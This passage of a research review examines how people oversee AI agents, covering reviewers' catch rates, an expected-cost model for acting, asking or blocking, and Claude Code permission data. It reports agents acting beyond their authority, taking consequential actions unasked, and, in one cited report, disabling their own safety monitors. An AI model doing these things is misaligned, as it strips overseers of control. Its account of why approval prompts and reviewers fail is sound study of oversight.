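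In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, though an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as copying the wrong price.

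In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant evidence. They compared this with the original display, using 24 correct and 24 wrong answers for each. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The detailed results imply that neither of the two additional correct judgements came from catching an error.

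| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, which is useful to someone with a lot of work to review. It didn't help them find more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed. The study had only 12 participants, so it may have missed a modest improvement in the number of errors found. Still, a company that judged the display by asking its staff how confident they felt would have drawn the wrong conclusion. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that programmers who checked an agent's finished code were often highly confident while missing silent defects.

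The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, participants saw a green tick beside it. Participants tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

People who check only the evidence an agent supplies also can't find a better source that it never opened. One participant in the third study could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. The people supervising Operator had a similar problem when they looked only at the product it had picked. In both cases, the agent had decided what they would examine, and they would have had to look where it hadn't to catch this kind of mistake.

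## Working out when an agent should act, ask or wait

A reviewer who catches only one dangerous action in seven can still be worth asking if asking takes little time and effort and a mistake would do enough harm. The catch rate is one of several quantities that determine whether an agent should ask. A standard way of weighing them comes from a 1999 paper about a program that made calendar appointments.

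### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When Horvitz wrote *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that act for users or better tools for users to operate themselves. He argued for combining the two and listed twelve principles for doing so. Several apply to programs that have to guess what the user wants. Such a program should weigh the benefits of acting against the harm of a wrong guess, and ask about important uncertainties while taking into account that needless questions bother the user. When it is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. Users should also be able to start and stop it easily.

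Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing. If it couldn't work out the day, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

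LookOut chose by comparing the expected value of each option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an email mentions lunch on Tuesday, and let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment. This table uses invented values from 0 to 1.

| What LookOut does | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if they don't | Expected value |
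|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8*p* |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2*p* |
| Acts | 1.0 | 0 | *p* |

Doing nothing and asking have the same expected value when *p* is 0.4, and asking and acting have the same expected value when *p* is 0.75. These are the two thresholds:

```
0 ----- do nothing ----- 0.40 ----- ask ----- 0.75 ----- act ----- 1
          probability that the user wants the appointment
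```

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. A question is more disruptive if the user is concentrating on something else. If both values for asking drop by 0.1, asking is best only when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.625. If they drop by 0.2, asking is never best, and LookOut should act if *p* is above 0.56 and otherwise do nothing. Horvitz let users change the values or set the thresholds directly.

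LookOut's decision was easier than an AI agent's for two reasons. A wrong guess did little harm, since the user could close the appointment window. The user could also answer LookOut's question, because people generally know whether they want to schedule lunch. But a user whose coding agent asks to run a deletion command may not know whether the command is safe, and may give the wrong answer.

### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

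Let *p* now be the chance that the agent's action is right, and *H* the harm if it is wrong. If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*.

Asking has a cost *c*, mostly the user's time. If the action is wrong, the reviewer stops it with probability *d*, the catch rate, so the expected harm from the actions they miss is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H*. Reviewers also sometimes refuse actions that were fine. If they do this with probability *f*, and each such refusal costs *r*, that adds *pfr*. Asking is therefore better than acting when

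(1 − *p*)*H* > *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* + *pfr*

which simplifies to

**(1 − *p*)*dH* > *c* + *pfr***

The left side is the harm that asking prevents, and the right side is the burden of asking. The comparison is like the one that gave the invoice agent's break-even failure rate, but it gives the amount of harm at which asking becomes worthwhile.

Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time, a prompt takes one minute, and the reviewer never refuses a sound action. Asking is then worth the time when *H* is more than 1 / (0.01 × *d*) minutes. The table uses the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands and, for comparison, that of a much better reviewer.

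| Reviewer | Catch rate | Asking pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who catches nine mistakes in ten | 0.9 | 111 minutes |
| The average tester | 0.136 | 735 minutes, or about 12 hours |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours |

If a bad deletion would take an eight-hour day to repair, the agent should ask the first reviewer but not the other two, because asking those two would take more time than it saved.

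Wrong refusals further raise the amount of harm at which asking becomes worthwhile. In Yan's experiment, the people who answered every prompt had a catch rate of 59.6%, but they also refused 5.9% of the required actions. At that catch rate, asking would be worthwhile above 168 minutes of harm if there were no wrong refusals, but only above 266 minutes if each wrong refusal wasted ten minutes.

The formula's inputs are hard to get. For example, a company that counts only the mistakes people have found will overestimate *p*. The formula also leaves out any effect that one prompt has on the others.

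### Fewer questions, in better places

If the prompts themselves caused the testers' catch rate to fall during a session, each prompt takes a minute to answer and also makes the user less likely to catch a mistake at a later one.

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in an afternoon, and one of them would do 3,000 minutes of harm. If the agent asks about all 60 and the dangerous one comes late, the user has a 5% chance of catching it. On average, the prompts prevent 150 minutes of harm and take 60 minutes to answer, a net gain of 90 minutes. If the agent asks only about the six riskiest actions, and the dangerous one is among them, the user has a 17% chance of catching it, like a tester early in a session. Those prompts prevent an average of 510 minutes of harm and take 6 minutes to answer. Asking about six would still be slightly better even if the dangerous action were among them only one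 time in five.

This example assumes that people pay more attention when they get fewer prompts, and Yan's experiment found no sign of that. The case for choosing the questions well is stronger because it doesn't depend on attention. If the agent asks only about actions that are wrong 1 time in 10, instead of 1 time in 100, the average tester's threshold falls from 735 minutes to 74. If the error rate stayed at 1 in 100, even a tester who caught every wrong action would have a threshold of 100 minutes.

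People who get too many prompts may also turn them off, in which case the prompts catch nothing. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Planning is often a better time for an agent to ask a question than just before it acts. In Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. A question such as "Which folders count as unused?" concerns something the user is already deciding. If the agent instead waits until it has written the deletion command, the user has to work out what the agent decided before they can judge the command.

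### When asking isn't enough

By the formula, greater harm always strengthens the case for asking over acting. But even if the agent asks, the expected harm from missed mistakes is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H*, which can be very large if nobody can undo the action. The designer can instead block the agent from taking that kind of action, so that a person has to do it.

Blocking also wastes time, since most of the blocked actions would have been fine. Suppose a person needs 30 minutes to do one by hand. With the same agent as before, the best choice depends on the harm, measured in minutes, and the catch rate.

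| Catch rate | Let the agent act | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 111 | 111 to 28,700 | above 28,700 |
| 0.136 | below 735 | 735 to 3,320 | above 3,320 |
| 0.05 | below 2,000 | 2,000 to 3,020 | above 3,020 |

Approval prompts are the best choice over a wide range of potential harm when the reviewer is good. A tired reviewer narrows that range so much that the designer is nearly always better off either blocking the agent or letting it act without approval.

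Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses. A company can absorb a hundred wasted afternoons, but it might not survive losing the only copy of its customer records, even if the two have the same expected cost. This is a reason to block some actions at a lower expected harm than the table implies.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks some actions for this reason. Its automated reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

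An agent can also make its action less harmful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this. The same instruction doesn't justify permanent deletion as easily. An agent that uses the Trash may not need to ask, and it follows Horvitz's advice to do less under uncertainty.

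### When to check a long task

An agent working through a long task may build on an early mistake for many steps before anyone sees it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use agents for jobs such as planning a trip and editing images. Most of them checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the problem. Then they told the agent how to correct the faulty step and waited while it redid the work from there.

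Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses when to ask the user to check, to minimise the expected total time. Frequent checks take time, but infrequent ones leave more steps to search and redo after a mistake. For each possible interval between checks, the model adds up the time to confirm the result and the expected time to diagnose a mistake, correct it and redo steps. It calculates that expected time by weighting each possible position of the first mistake by its probability. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint from every step.

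The benefit of having the user check partway through a task depends heavily on when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose an image-editing job has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent runs all 12 steps and then redoes 11 of them, which takes 230 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps and continues with the remaining eight, for a total of 150 seconds. But if the mistake is at step 11, the agent needs 140 seconds either way, and the extra check only adds to the user's work.

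Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents as they shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

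The time saved would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, and the researchers set the agents' accuracy so low that only about a third of tasks would have finished without one. Participants compared the model's timing only with a check at the end, so we don't know whether they would have done just as well with a check every four steps.

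A bigger problem for oversight is the model's assumption that the user recognises a mistake whenever they check. In the earlier observations, people missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials. A missed mistake could make an intermediate check worse than no check, because the model treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct. If the user wrongly approves step 4, they will start any later search at step 5 and won't find the cause.

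The model also accounts only for time, so it leaves out mistakes that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. They also found that people expected simple tasks to need fewer checks, even though agents often failed to fill a shopping cart, which many considered trivial. An agent's measured error rate is therefore a better guide to when it should ask than how easy the task looks.

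### Working while the question waits

An agent that has asked a question can sometimes keep working while it waits for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person supervising several agents, each missing a fact it needs. An agent buying equipment, for example, may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. At each point it can search past orders for the answer, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing prices. The model assigns separate penalties to searching, interrupting the person, using their time to answer, and finishing late.

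Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the past orders contain the delivery time, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, after two to 14%, and after three to 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. At some point asking becomes better than searching again.

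When an agent should ask depends on more than its uncertainty. An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, since the person may answer while it continues, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer next depends on everything waiting, so a rule that scores each agent separately can't always give the best order.

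Wang and colleagues propose a policy that accounts for how pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assume every answer is correct, which is more plausible when the agent asks about a delivery time than when it asks whether a command is safe.

Sometimes an agent should wait before asking. Horvitz measured how long people spent on an email before opening the calendar, and found that they wanted more time with longer messages. LookOut therefore delayed its offer of help until the user had probably finished reading.

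### Risk, goals and authority

An agent can be unsure whether an action is safe, what the user wants, or whether it has permission. Designers often treat these as one problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses between acting and asking, and a human who chooses between trusting and overseeing. In its experiments, the AI is told to ask if the task is ambiguous, the action could be risky or irreversible, or it is unsure how to interpret the request. The AI outputs the same single word in each case. A real user would need to know why it is asking, because the reason affects whether they can give a useful answer.

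| What the agent is unsure about | A question it might ask | What the user needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Will this command delete anything you need?" | Knowledge of what the command does and what the files contain |
| The goal | "Which of these three flavours would you like?" | Their own preference |
| Authority | "You asked me to review your calendar. May I also move a meeting?" | The right to decide, and an idea of the consequences |

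The low catch rates in Anthropic's experiment came from prompts about risk, where testers had to spot the danger themselves. Users should do much better with questions about their goals, because they know best what they want. In the formula, *d* is close to 1 for a question of taste, so asking can be worthwhile even when a wrong choice does little harm.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, built an agent that pauses for such questions. It operates websites for blind and low-vision users, who may not know what other options are on the page. In an earlier field study, one user asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water, and it picked one of several equally priced flavours without mentioning the others. Interviews about ambiguous tasks like this one showed that in 95% of cases participants hadn't realised they had a choice.

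At each step, Morae checks whether several options fit the request and whether the user has left out something important. If so, it gathers enough details for an informed choice before it pauses and shows the options. It gathers the details first because a question about flavours, for example, is of little use until the agent has found out which ones the shop sells.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae succeeded at 65.6% of those, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On the other half, Morae did worse than Operator, succeeding at 44.8% against 55.5%. About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or badly timed, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made.

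Ten blind and low-vision people then tried both agents, and all ten preferred Morae. They took longer with it, at 129 seconds per task compared with 87, but completed more tasks and made more choices that matched their preferences.

An agent can have every fact it needs and still need permission to act. Pochampally separates questions about authority from requests for missing information. An agent that has found two files called "final_report.pdf" needs to know which one the user means, while an agent about to delete a file permanently needs permission. In follow-up tests, a plain "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but it worked far less reliably when the agent had mixed a request for permission with a request for information. If an agent asks "Shall I delete the old report?" and there are two old reports, a yes gives it permission without telling it which file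 to delete.

### Acting without authority

An agent has to recognise that it lacks permission before it can ask for it. Pochampally tested this with pairs of scenarios that differed in whether the user had requested an action. In one pair, the agent could move a meeting in both scenarios, but the user asked for the move in one and only for a report of calendar conflicts in the other. Across 12 such pairs, all ten models were less willing to act without a request, by 78 to 100 percentage points. In other pairs, making the action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points, though some of these pairs also differed in other ways.

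In those tests the models only judged a proposed action. When they had to do the task themselves with simulated tools, every model asked permission less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that asks a model whether it would seek permission could therefore badly overestimate how often it will.

Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. The agents tested exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they had asked the user first. This doesn't prove that asking prevented it, because a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less.

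*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents failing to carry out work as users expected. In 7.5% of these reports the agent acted outside the task, in 4.2% it took a consequential action without asking, and in only 1.2% it asked unnecessarily. One user wanted only advice on a document, but the agent started rewriting it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or weakened safety monitoring, perhaps because they read routine instructions as wider permission (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

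The Reddit percentages don't measure how often each failure happens, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than an annoying prompt. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, unnecessary asking averaged about 1.9 and bypassing security controls about 4.2. Participants also tended to expect the more severe failures to be harder to notice. If they are right, users are least likely to catch the most harmful failures, so designers can't rely on them to spot an agent that has exceeded its authority.

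When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, they followed it almost perfectly. A company can therefore avoid many questions about authority by writing down what the agent may do, such as moving internal meetings but not those with clients. But in real use agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions, which accounted for 13.0% of the failures in the Reddit posts. The user who wanted only advice would have been safer giving the agent permission to read the document but not to edit it.

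## What users say they want, and what they do

When a company writes rules for what its agent may do, its users are the obvious people to ask. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of US adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives. That is a stated preference for control, meaning what people say about how much they want to decide for themselves. Stated preferences are easy to collect, but they vary with the wording of the question, and people's settings and clicks often suggest the opposite.

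### How much of the task?

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI and 62% had a positive view of it, so the sample leaves out many of the people least likely to want an agent. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

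| Area | "None" | "The entire amount" |
|---|---|---|
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The other answers were "a little" (17.7%), "a moderate amount" (25.6%) and "a lot" (25.8%). Personal finance drew above-average shares of answers at both ends of the scale, so a single setting for financial tasks would suit neither group. The question assumed an AI that could do the job, so the answers are a poor guide to how much initiative people would allow an agent that makes mistakes.

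Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegation involves execution, collaboration, leadership and final authority, and that people judge these separately. Someone planning a trip might let an agent do all the searching and form-filling (execution), discuss hotels with it as it works (collaboration), decide what it should look for first (leadership) and make the final decision on payment (authority). Wanting to stay involved doesn't mean wanting a less capable agent. In the survey, people who thought a task needed more collaboration didn't want the AI to do less of the work, after the researchers adjusted for their other answers.

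The study had no rating question about final authority, so the evidence on it comes from 2,156 written answers by people who wanted at least some AI involvement. About 66% of the answers requested help or advice, 48% requested that the AI carry out the task, and 26% requested both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy" and say participants often favoured it, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the person. Other respondents may have assumed they would have the final say, or may not have thought about it.

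More people choose approval when a survey offers it. For *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), Zepf, Stampf and colleagues asked 126 drivers, mostly in Germany, how much a car should do by itself for each of 14 functions. Drivers could choose more than one level.

| What the car does | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the driver acts without support | 575 |
| Suggests or preselects options | 465 |
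| Acts if the driver approves | 534 |
| Acts unless the driver vetoes it | 258 |
| Acts | 245 |

Drivers chose approval twice as often as a veto. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average preferred level was 1.48 for overtaking the vehicle ahead and 1.11 for changing the song, so their preferences didn't simply follow danger.

Those averages are a poor guide to what any one driver wants. Differences between the functions explained a fifth of the variation in answers, and differences in how much initiative people generally wanted explained another fifth. The remaining 60% was a mixture of noise and individual preferences about particular functions. For example, a driver might want the car to choose the route but never to adjust the seat. Zepf and colleagues gave drivers no situation to imagine, which probably added to the noise. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes similar variety in a survey of 203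 people in the US about an imagined assistant's access to their data. The same person might share their location with one app and refuse it to another.

### Delegation regret

The people in these surveys judged agents they had to imagine. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed 20 computer science students using a real one, the open-source agent OpenClaw. They selected the 20 from 64 students who had answered a screening survey about automated systems. In that survey, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help, 6% preferred full delegation, and 5% wanted to do everything by hand.

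Each of the 20 students used the agent for five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule and emailing a professor. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task.

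Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user regrets that the agent did something they would not have authorised, not that it made an error. A more accurate agent would cause just as much of this regret if it still acted without asking, so the remedy is different from the one for errors. Some students had a milder version of this when OpenClaw saved their schedule as a new file. The schedule was useful, but the file surprised eight of them.

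The definition fits the file case better than the email case. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to write an email and send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". The student had given permission to send the email before it was written, and wanted to give permission again after reading it.

Quality may also explain some of the regret. Students rated the email task 3.70 for success and every other task at least 4.30. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people most want to approve an action when it is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They point to a task in which the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, where the stakes were highest but students least wanted a prompt. But the agent only identified the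 file and left the submission to the student, so the comparison better supports the idea that people want to approve actions more than advice. The researchers accept that they can't tell which property of the email mattered.

All 20 were also new to delegating work to this kind of agent. Each saw one email go out, and someone who has to approve 50 a day might answer differently.

### Reasons for wanting control

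Distrust is the most obvious reason. Wheeler and colleagues found that for each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale, people wanted almost half a point more automation, after adjustment for their other answers. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of that task automated.

Evidence is mixed on whether privacy concerns make people want less automation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62% of the software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, privacy concern didn't predict how much automation people wanted once the researchers adjusted for trust and other answers. The adjustment could hide a real effect, because people who worry about their data probably also trust the agent less. Worried people may also withhold sensitive data but still delegate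 the task.

Other reasons have less to do with how well the agent works. The student's email went out under the student's name, so the professor would reasonably hold the student responsible for it, whoever chose the words. Taste may explain why drivers were so reluctant to let the car change the song, since a good choice is simply one they like. People who worried that automating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less automation.

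People also want to feel that an action is their own. Psychologists call this a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot and rate their sense of agency on a five-point scale. The version they would steer themselves by remote control scored highest. By the researchers' estimates, the others lowered the rating by these amounts:

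| How the robot works | Drop in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 0.9 points |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.9 points |
| A professional steers it remotely | 2.0 points |

When a robot acted by itself, people lost much less of their sense of agency if they had taught it what to do. The effect sizes are rough because the sample was small, young and mostly female, and no participant used a robot. If the pattern holds for AI agents, a user who writes the agent's standing instructions might feel more ownership of its actions than one who works under someone else's, even if neither approves each step.

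Reasons like these can justify keeping control even when it doesn't improve the outcome. Someone who enjoys planning holidays can reasonably keep doing it even if an agent would plan a cheaper one, and someone who wants to write to a friend in their own words can do so even if the agent would write a better letter. But this justification only covers things that are the person's own to decide. A clerk who likes approving payments is handling the company's money, so if the clerk's approvals catch no bad payments, the company needs another reason to keep the approval prompt.

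### Feeling in control

People can feel more in control of an agent when they control less of what it does. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, each person supplied real information about themselves that they didn't want the others to know. One group had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. In a second group, the agent asked only when a separate model detected something sensitive. The third group could only watch.

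People whose agent asked only about risky messages rated their sense of control about half a point higher than people whose agent asked about every message (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them without helping them decide. That is plausible, but they didn't measure fatigue, and asking only about risky messages might also reassure people that the agent can tell when it should ask.

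The researchers also report that people whom the agent asked only about risky messages were better at noticing leaks. When the agent had access to everything, 68% of them recognised that its messages contained something they had marked as sensitive, compared with 62% of people who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. Each group had about 50 people, so the difference between 68% and 62% is about three people, which could easily be chance.

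The model that looked for sensitive information missed about one in six of the messages that contained it. Someone who reviews every message still has a chance to stop those. In the other design, the agent sends them without asking, so the people who felt more in control could not stop them.

Yan found a similar mismatch in the experiment on permission policies. Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between designs, but those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest actions that went too far. A company that surveyed its staff on how much control they felt would have had no reason to prefer any one design.

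### What people do with the controls

In Yan's experiment, the 35 participants who wrote rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked them about actions beyond its task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%. Participants who had no rules and answered a prompt for every action approved 40% of such requests.

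Some of that gap arose because participants who strongly objected to the agent reading private messages could choose "never" and not see the prompt, while more permissive participants still saw it. Yan also placed some later recruits in the rules group without randomising. But the approvals show that by "ask" these participants meant they wanted to decide later, and they usually said yes when prompted.

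Data from real use cover far more people, but only one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025 changed their supervision with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

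Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This fits both trends, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

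By the summer of 2026, many users let agents run some commands without individual approval. Some bypassed the permission checks altogether. Anthropic found that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets certain commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

These rules can permit more than users intended. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent that can run any Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user who was only tired of approving the same test script might not realise this, but their settings file would look like that of someone who wanted an agent with very few limits.

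Practitioners gave mixed accounts of their own habits. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which is another reason to treat self-reported care with caution.

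The surveys of how much control people want and the Claude Code data don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different people and tasks. A retired teacher who wants to approve every email and a programmer who has turned off approval prompts for test runs could both be doing what they say they want.

### Trust, fatigue or something else

Even for the same product, there are several ways to explain why experienced users approve more automatically and interrupt more.

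| Explanation | Why automatic approval would rise | Why interruptions would rise |
|---|---|---|
| Growing trust | The agent has done well so far | Users learn to recognise when it is going wrong |
| Fatigue | Users are sick of prompts | Without prompts, interrupting is the main way left to stop an action |
| Defaults | Prompts are on at first, and users take time to change the setting | Users who change it can no longer refuse at a prompt |
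| Harder tasks | There are too many steps to approve one by one | There is more to correct |
| Different people | Those who dislike checking each step use the agent more | Frequent users may be people who like to steer |

There is some evidence that people supervise an agent less as they come to trust it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It would be reasonable to supervise an agent less closely as it improves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 32% of respondents said they stepped back after an agent had proved reliable.

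The same study has plenty of evidence of fatigue. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and only test the result. More interruptions don't rule out fatigue. Tired users who have turned off the prompts may watch less closely than before and still interrupt more often, because the prompts no longer give them a chance to say no.

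Defaults matter because Claude Code originally required approval for each action, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some new users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to set it up. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users could not always control those guardrails. Someone who turns off the prompts in such a product may still want another kind of control. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Since August 2026, when Anthropic began to make auto mode the default, a user in auto mode may never have chosen it.

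Harder tasks could raise both figures without any change in the user's attitude. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Harder tasks might also mean longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt. A user who interrupts once for every ten minutes of the agent's work will interrupt about 5% of 30-second turns and about 9% of 54-second turns, without watching any more closely.

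Users who become experienced may also differ from those who don't. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and February, when Anthropic published the study, averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 28 of the 80 do, the share of automatic approvers rises from 20% to 42% without any user changing their behavior.

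Anthropic could separate these explanations better by following the same users through tasks of similar difficulty, or by randomly assigning their starting settings. A company with a few dozen users can ask them directly. An employee who has turned off the prompts might trust the agent with everything, or might only want it to stop asking about test runs. The company can't tell which from its logs, and an employee who only wants fewer questions about test runs needs a narrower rule.

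## Whether wanting control goes with overseeing well

Suppose a company asks its staff how much control they want over a new agent, then gives approval prompts to those who want to approve every action and an agent that works alone to everyone else. This policy makes sense if the people who ask for prompts are the ones who will catch bad actions. It could also make sense if people supervise better with a design they like, or at a level of control they chose themselves. Any of these assumptions could be true without the others. For example, a clerk who hates giving up control may be poor at spotting bad payments but still spot a few more with a design they like.

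Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly with automation simpler than an AI agent and mostly without measuring oversight. They recorded, for example, how steadily people flew a simulated aircraft or how directly a robot arm moved. People can score well on such measures because the automation worked, even if they would not have noticed a failure.

A high catch rate doesn't prove good oversight either, because anyone can stop every bad action by refusing everything. People who want control may just refuse more. Psychologists get around this with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. They convert the share of wrong actions refused and the share of sound actions refused into z-scores, which are positions on a bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. These two reviewers are invented:

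| Reviewer | Wrong actions refused | Sound actions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses readily | 8 of 10 | 40 of 100 | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 |
| Refuses rarely | 6 of 10 | 5 of 100 | 0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.89 |

The reviewer who refuses readily catches a larger share of the wrong actions but is worse at telling them from sound ones. The statistic d′ measures this ability, and it would be 0 for a reviewer whose refusals had nothing to do with whether the action was wrong.

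### Do people who want more control oversee better?

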